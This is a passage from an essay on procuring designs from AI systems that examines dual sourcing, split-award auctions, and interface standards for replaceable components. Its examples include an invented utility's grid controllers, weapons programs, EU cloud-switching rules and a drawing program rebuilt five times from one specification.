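| Second supplier's share | Extra cost before competition | Price cut needed to break even | Plants that pause |
|---|---|---|---|
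| None | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 5.3% | 86% |
| 30% | 9.9% | 9.0% | 78% |
| 50% | 11.1% | 10.0% | 70% |

A buyer who mainly wants continuity can keep a small second supplier, as long as it could expand quickly. But giving that supplier a tenth of the orders hardly dilutes the first one's lean, and already incurs half the extra cost of an even split. Raising its share from 30 to 50 percent dilutes the lean much further for little more money. If the second source were a copy of the first, the last column would stay at 90 percent throughout.

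Whether competition cuts the price enough depends on how suppliers bid. *Split Awards, Procurement, and Innovation* (Anton and Yao, 1989) models auctions in which each supplier bids one price for the whole order and another for a share of it. Suppose either of two suppliers could make all the controllers for $10 million, or half of them for $4.5 million because it would avoid paying overtime. If only one could win the order, competition should push the price down to about $10 million.

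Now suppose the buyer allows a split, and both suppliers ask $11 million for the whole order or $5.5 million for half. The buyer pays $11 million either way, so assume it splits the order. Each supplier then makes a profit of $1 million. To win the whole order, a supplier would have to bid below $11 million, and it would earn less than $1 million. Neither has a reason to undercut the other, even though they never discussed prices. Allowing the split lowers production costs by $1 million, but the buyer pays $1 million more.

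Such an arrangement is fragile because either supplier can make a split expensive by asking a very high price for its share. *Coordination in split award auctions* (Anton and Yao, 1992) describes this as a veto. Pratt's 1984 prices could have worked as a veto, but the Air Force paid extra to keep both companies in business.

A buyer may still benefit from allowing splits. Anton and Yao's 1989 model suggests that the effect of splits on suppliers' earlier investment can make up for the higher price. In *Split-Award Procurement Auctions with Uncertain Scale Economies*, Anton, Brusco and Lopomo (2009) found that when nobody knows in advance whether one supplier or two would be cheaper, allowing splits lowers the buyer's price in cases that end in a split and raises it in the others. The buyer pays less on average if splits are likely enough.

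The evidence on whether dual sourcing saves money on missiles is mixed. *A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* (1990) examined four missile programs and found that dual sourcing lost money in all of them. Such comparisons can mislead because the Pentagon didn't choose programs for dual sourcing at random. In *Does Dual Sourcing Lower Procurement Costs?*, Lyon (2006) found that the Pentagon used second suppliers more often after the first had shown quality problems. After correcting for this selection, Lyon found that dual sourcing significantly reduced costs.

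*Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement* (Lyon, 2000), an earlier version of the research, found no apparent savings from dual sourcing for simple missiles. For the average complex missile, dual sourcing lowered unit costs by its seventh year, though Lyon left open whether this justified the cost of transferring the technology. The 2006 article also found that the Pentagon used dual sourcing more where suppliers would have found it hard to collude tacitly. Buyers of AI designs may face a greater risk of such collusion because there are only a few leading AI developers.

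### When a second design is cheap

An AI system could make a second design very cheap, but design was only part of the cost of the F-35's second engine. Woolsey and colleagues estimated the total at $8.8 billion, including about $2.1 billion for 2008 to 2012, mostly for development and its tests. Even if the work in those years had been free, $6.7 billion would have remained.

GE and Pratt & Whitney each designed and manufactured their own engines, so a second design meant a second production line. An AI designer delivers only a design, so the buyer can ask several factories to bid to build it and get competition on manufacturing prices without a second designer.

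Suppose the utility's thousand controllers cost $10 million to build, an AI designer charges $20,000, and testing and certifying a design costs $1 million. Competition between designers could save at most the $20,000 fee, far less than the cost of certifying a second design. The utility would spend about 9 percent more to have two designs, or about 19 percent more if the designs used different hardware and each factory made only half the controllers. Continuity or limiting the first designer's influence would have to be worth that extra cost.

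The second certification might cost less than the first, since engineers could reuse the test equipment and the simulated grid faults. The time each design needs in service is harder to reduce. Woolsey and colleagues expected the F135 to reach 200,000 flight hours, their measure of maturity, two years later if half the aircraft used the other engine. A fault that appears once in every 1,000 years of operation would take about a year to show up among 1,000 identical controllers, but two years among 500.

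### Buying AI from several suppliers

Governments have begun to buy AI from several companies at once. In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it awarded contracts of the same size to Anthropic, Google and xAI. In August the General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for federal agencies, approved products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for government-wide use. All three companies charged a dollar or less per agency for the first year, so price gave agencies little reason to want several. In an April memorandum, the White House had directed agencies to encourage competition and avoid becoming locked in to one vendor.

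Large companies have also used models from more than one developer. In September 2025 Microsoft added Anthropic's models to its Copilot office assistant, which had relied on OpenAI's, and presented the change as giving customers a choice.

In June 2025, Anthropic gave the coding company Windsurf less than five days' notice before cutting off most of its direct access to Claude models. Windsurf bought some capacity from other companies that host Claude, a copied source that kept the same model and all its behavior. It also offered its users a discount on Google's Gemini, a separately designed source.

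On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. By 2 March, the State Department had moved its internal chatbot to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model almost a year old. The Pentagon got six months to switch. It had contracts with four AI companies, but Claude was the only model of theirs in regular use on its classified networks, so the other three companies weren't yet qualified second sources for that work. A federal judge temporarily blocked the order in late March.

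The dispute was about the influence a supplier had through the conditions it set on the use of its model. None of these buyers presented using several suppliers as a way to limit the cumulative effect of a model's unspecified choices. Their contracts might do little to limit it anyway, since models from different companies share many habits. In July 2025, a White House executive order addressed the leanings of AI models by telling agencies to require "ideological neutrality" in their contracts. It didn't ask them to choose suppliers whose models lean in different directions.

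## Interface standards and replaceable components

The last of the six premises is that the buyer can replace one designer with another. Switching AI systems can take only days, as it did at the State Department in 2026. Changing what a system has already designed is harder, just as an F-16 built for one engine couldn't take the other.

A component is *interchangeable* if another maker's version can replace it without changes to the rest of the system. *Interoperability* only means that parts work together. The invented utility's controllers might exchange messages with its control room even though only their designer knows the message format. *Portability* means that the buyer can take its specifications, files and records to another designer, who can continue the work.

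A buyer who changes designers also has to transfer the knowledge the old designer picked up on the job. Hickey (2026), in *Jas*, describes building a drawing program with Anthropic's Claude Code, which filled 57 files with notes on decisions and corrections over seven weeks. Without the notes, every session would have started afresh. The buyer may lose this knowledge unless the next system can use the notes.

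### Form, fit and function

Engineers often describe a replaceable part by its *form* (shape, size and weight), its *fit* (how it connects to its surroundings) and its *function* (what it does and how well). American defence contract rules use the same three words for the data needed to identify a physically and functionally interchangeable item. The data needn't describe how the item works inside.

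Early makers of interchangeable parts had the stricter aim of making parts that were copies of one another. By 1834, Simeon North's factory in Connecticut was making rifles whose parts would fit those from the federal armoury at Harpers Ferry, Virginia. The parts were interchangeable because both factories made the same rifle and checked its parts against matching gauges.

Specifying a component by its form, fit and function gives the second maker more freedom. The utility could specify a controller's case, sockets and messages, and let each designer write its own software. But if the specification leaves out how the controller should respond to a voltage dip, two interchangeable controllers may do opposite things when a dip occurs.

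### What a second designer needs

To replace a component, a second designer needs a complete description of the interface, tests that check whether a new part conforms, the legal right to use both, and enough skill to build from them.

A complete interface description has to cover meaning as well as format. For software interfaces in weapons, the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* lists both a machine-readable description of how values pass between components and documentation of what each field does. Suppose a message to a controller has a field called "ramp" with the value 120. The format may specify only that the value is a whole number between 0 and 600. A one-megawatt plant would take two minutes to return to full output if 120 means seconds, but about eight seconds if it means kilowatts per second.

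Good tests are harder to get from AI systems than good designs. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) gave agents running six recent models the written specifications of 165 open-source applications and had them write tests. The best agent's tests caught 55 percent of the faults planted in the applications, and four of the six agents caught less than 40 percent. The agents seemed to understand the specifications, since the programs they built to meet them passed up to 93 percent of the reference tests. A buyer may therefore find it easier to commission a replacement component than to check whether it meets its specification.

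Tests also have to accept every design that meets the specification. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four coding agents received a specification and a working example and had to write checks that would accept correct programs and reject incorrect ones. None did so reliably on more than 63 percent of the tasks. A check that wrongly rejects a correct program may force every replacement to copy an arbitrary choice in the original. This could easily happen if the first designer writes the tests for its own component.

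Legal rights can prevent a replacement that is technically possible. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025) describes a Navy missile program that never obtained the rights to the data it would need for a modular design, so future upgrades may take longer and attract fewer bidders. Even open standards are not always free, since many come from groups of companies that charge for access.

When a second designer fails to build a part, the description it was given may be at fault. *SpecForge* (2026) tested an agent on adding features to existing software, varying only the text that described the software. The agent succeeded on 22 percent of the easier tasks with the least helpful description and 74.5 percent with the most helpful, which came from the paper's own method. There were only 15 easier tasks, but the gap is large enough that a buyer should improve a poor description before deciding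 that nobody else can build the part.

### The American rule on modular weapons

Section 4401 of Title 10 of the United States Code requires major weapons programs that receive certain approvals after 1 January 2019 to use a *modular open system approach*, but only "to the maximum extent practicable". In this approach, components such as engines and sensors connect through defined interfaces, so that the military can add, remove or replace them throughout a weapon's life. Congress extended the requirement to other programs in 2021.

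GAO examined 20 programs that began after the law passed. Fourteen reported using the approach to at least some extent, though some of these aimed mainly to make the weapon work with other systems. None of the 20 had formally compared the costs with the benefits. Only four had listed the minimum set of major components when they asked companies for proposals. If the buyer doesn't specify which components must be separable, the contractor decides how to divide the system.

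Whether a program adopts a modular design can depend heavily on the people in charge. The Navy and the Air Force were both adapting the same older missile. Navy program officials decided that a modular design wasn't practicable, citing a lack of funds, and couldn't recall whether anyone had analysed the business case. The Air Force program also planned at first to repackage the existing systems, but senior officials rejected the plan and required modular interfaces, expecting higher costs at first and cheaper upgrades later.

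By August 2026 the Pentagon had carried out only three of GAO's 14 recommendations. In June a Pentagon representative told GAO that the department planned to stop setting these requirements in its own policy, and that leaders would instead make clear that they expected every program to use the approach.

### Switching cloud providers in Europe

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), known as the Data Act, is mostly about portability. Cloud providers must remove obstacles that keep customers from ending a contract, moving their data and digital assets, or signing with a competitor. Providers of basic computing infrastructure must also take reasonable steps to help a departing customer achieve "functional equivalence" on the new service. Other providers must offer open interfaces free of charge.

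Linklaters' *EU – The "Data Act"* describes functional equivalence as producing materially comparable outcomes from the same inputs, and predicts many practical and technical problems. Providers must stop charging for switching by January 2027.

The switching rules are still in dispute. They have applied since 12 September 2025, but two months later the European Commission proposed exempting some contracts signed on or before that date. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* calls the exemptions rather narrow. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026), switching was one of the two most contentious issues for businesses as the Council and Parliament considered the proposal in June 2026.

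These rights help less if an AI designer has built a program around one provider's services. Catal and colleagues found that agents often reuse their first choice of provider in unrelated files. The customer can take the program and its data elsewhere, but someone has to rewrite every part that calls a service the new provider doesn't offer in the same form.

### Behaviour the interface never promised

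A replacement can meet its specification and still break the system. Software engineers call the reason *Hyrum's law*, after Hyrum Wright of Google. Once an interface has enough users, each of its observable behaviors will have somebody depending on it, even those its documentation doesn't guarantee.

Suppose the utility's interface requires controllers to answer a message within one second, and the first designer's controllers always answer within 20 milliseconds. A programmer notices this and sets the control room software to treat any controller that takes longer than 100 milliseconds as offline. Later, the utility installs a second designer's controllers, which answer in 300 milliseconds. They pass every conformance test, but the control room software treats them all as offline.

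If each of 300 programs has an independent 1 percent chance of relying on a particular behaviour that the interface standard does not promise, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

Hyrum's law is particularly important for cumulative influence because it describes how an unspecified choice becomes a requirement. Nobody decided that controllers had to answer within 100 milliseconds, but every later designer must now match the speed of the first designer's controller or persuade someone to change the control room.

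One remedy is to vary, from the beginning, behaviour that the standard doesn't promise. The Go programming language, for example, deliberately varies the order in which it visits the items in one common kind of collection, so that programmers can't rely on it. The utility could similarly add random delays to its controllers' answers during testing. This would reveal the control room's reliance on fast answers without slowing the plants in service.

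### Who writes the interface

Replacing components does not change the choices built into the interface. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) argues that people should review specifications instead of every line of generated code, because an error in a specification passes into every program generated from it. A designer's bias can spread the same way. For example, Ethereum's client teams write separate programs but build them all from shared specifications.

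Suppose the utility's first designer writes a controller interface whose only command for voltage dips switches the pause on or off. Another designer's controller might be able to halve its output instead, but the control room would have no way to request that. Replacing all thousand controllers would not remove this limit, because the new ones would still use the first designer's interface. Whoever writes an interface may therefore have more lasting influence than the designer of any component.

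A standard that many companies agree on has several authors. Under Section 4401, weapons programs originally had to follow widely supported, consensus-based standards where suitable ones existed. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY2026 NDAA Executive Summary* describes a change that would require non-proprietary, machine-readable interfaces "without specifying consensus-based standards". War on the Rocks, a defence website, reports that the act Congress passed in December 2025 now requires interfaces of this kind. Programs could then avoid waiting for a committee to agree, but a single contractor might write an interface that reflects its own preferences, even if every manufacturer can use it.

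Consensus isn't enough either, since the inverter makers of 2016 had taken their shared settings from an industry standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet, also requires at least two independent implementations that work together before a specification can reach its highest status. A buyer of AI designs could likewise have two dissimilar designers build to a draft interface before people approve the interface.

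### When the replacement has the same habits

Even when a component is easy to replace, its replacement can have the same bias. Suppose the utility replaces 50 of its 1,000 controllers each year. If the new designer chooses the pause as often as the old one did, after ten years the utility will have paid for 500 replacements without changing the share of plants that pause.

A designer that can read the old component's code may copy its choices, as the agents that translated Bun had the opportunity to do. A buyer who wants different choices should give the new designer only the specification, not the old code.

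### Rebuilding a component as a test

The most direct test of whether a component is replaceable is to replace it. The utility could give a second designer the interface description and conformance tests for one controller, but not the old code or any recordings of its behaviour. Engineers would then connect the new controller to a simulated plant and a copy of the real control room, and record everything that goes wrong.

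| Result | Likely explanation | What the buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The designer has to ask or guess | The description is incomplete | Add the missing information |
| The new part fails a conformance test | The part is faulty, or the test demands something the specification doesn't | Compare the test with the specification first |
| The new part passes, but another part stops working | The other part relied on unpromised behaviour | Remove the dependence or write the behaviour into the specification |
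| Everything works, but the new part behaves differently | The specification left a choice open | Decide whether the choice matters |
| Everything works and nothing changes | The part is replaceable, or the two designers share habits | Repeat the test with a less similar designer |

AI designers may produce the first result less often than they should. When the specification in Hickey's project allowed several reasonable readings, Claude confidently picked one without mentioning the others. The buyer can ask for a list of assumptions, but a designer can list only those it recognises. If the original component's code is public, the second designer may also have seen it in training and may reproduce its choices from memory.

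A utility would probably test only a sample of its components. If ten chosen at random all passed, it could be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 26 percent of its components would fail (0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05). It should therefore start by testing the components it would most need to replace.

### Five programs from one specification

Hickey's project shows how much the code needed beyond a shared specification can vary when a program is rebuilt, although it wasn't designed to test replaceability. Over seven weeks of evenings, an estimated 120 to 160 hours, Hickey and Claude built five versions of the drawing program from a shared specification of about 23,000 lines. Four were in Rust, Swift, OCaml and Python, and the fifth, less complete, ran in a web browser. Each version reads the specification when it starts and builds its menus and panels from it, with separate code for whatever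 the specification can't express. The panel for choosing colours took 890 lines of specification. The OCaml version needed no further code for it, but the Rust version needed about 1,300 lines.

Comparing the versions revealed choices that Hickey hadn't realised he'd left open. A user could pick green, drag the saturation down to zero, which makes the colour grey, and drag it back up. The Swift and OCaml versions went back to green, but the Python and Rust versions turned red. The specification didn't cover whether the program should remember a hue it couldn't display. Similarly, three of the four main versions erased the settings for the other inks when the user set black to 100 percent. Hickey decided that the program should keep those settings, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong behaviour.

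Hickey writes that most gaps in the specification appear as soon as there is a second version. These two cases suggest that this depends on which versions the buyer has. Of the six possible pairs among the four main versions, four would have exposed the hue problem and only three the ink problem. Any three versions would have exposed the hue problem, and three of the four possible groups of three would have exposed the ink problem.

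The five versions are far from independent. Hickey built them all with two models from one company, and reused or translated the same interpreter, the program that reads the specification, for each version. Hickey also revised the specification whenever a disagreement exposed a gap, so the project doesn't show that a designer could have built a replacement from the original specification alone. Nor can it reveal a choice that is the same in all five versions, and Hickey acknowledges that Claude's training is a common influence on them.

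Two software engineers discussed the paper on a mailing list about system safety. Jones (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, observed that the question of correctness had shifted from the code to the specification. Thomas (2026) replied that Hickey doesn't claim the method makes software highly dependable, and hoped for more research before anyone used it to justify safety-critical systems.

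The case for rebuilding to find unspecified choices is stronger, because the versions only need to differ somewhere, not to be independent. Rebuilding also seems practical, although checking took a lot of time. The colour panel alone had 98 manual checks, or 490 across five versions, and manual testing took more of Hickey's remaining time than writing the specification or the code.

### What standards cost

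A standard interface keeps designers from tailoring the components on either side of it to each other. For example, if the utility's standard requires controllers to report to the control room once a second, no designer can use the control room to coordinate plants during a dip that lasts a twentieth of a second. However, officials told GAO that published interfaces may help attackers find weaknesses.

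Adding a standard interface to an existing design can be expensive. The Air Force dropped plans for a modular radar on its B-52 bombers partly because the work would have cost $40 million to $60 million. Operating and maintaining a weapon accounts for about 70 percent of its lifetime cost, so cheaper upgrades could plausibly repay the expense. But nobody seems to have measured the long-term savings well. The Pentagon gave GAO only two analyses of them, one unvalidated and the other from a graduate program.

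If a replaceable design costs a utility an extra $300,000 and would save it $4 million if it had to change designers, the design is worth the extra money when the chance of a change is above 7.5 percent. This calculation leaves out any bargaining power the utility gains because its supplier knows it could leave.

Standards can also delay improvements, because everyone has to agree on a change and then adopt it. IEEE 1547, the standard behind many of the inverter settings in 2016, dates from 2003. It didn't require small generators to keep running through voltage dips until a revision in 2018, and the matching test procedures followed in 2020. Equipment already in service could keep its old settings for years after that.

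Because of these costs, GAO's report advises against opening all of a weapon's interfaces, which may number in the thousands. It recommends concentrating on parts that are likely to change, that often fail, or that must work with other systems. A buyer who wants to limit one designer's influence would also need to open the interfaces that determine how hundreds of components behave at once.
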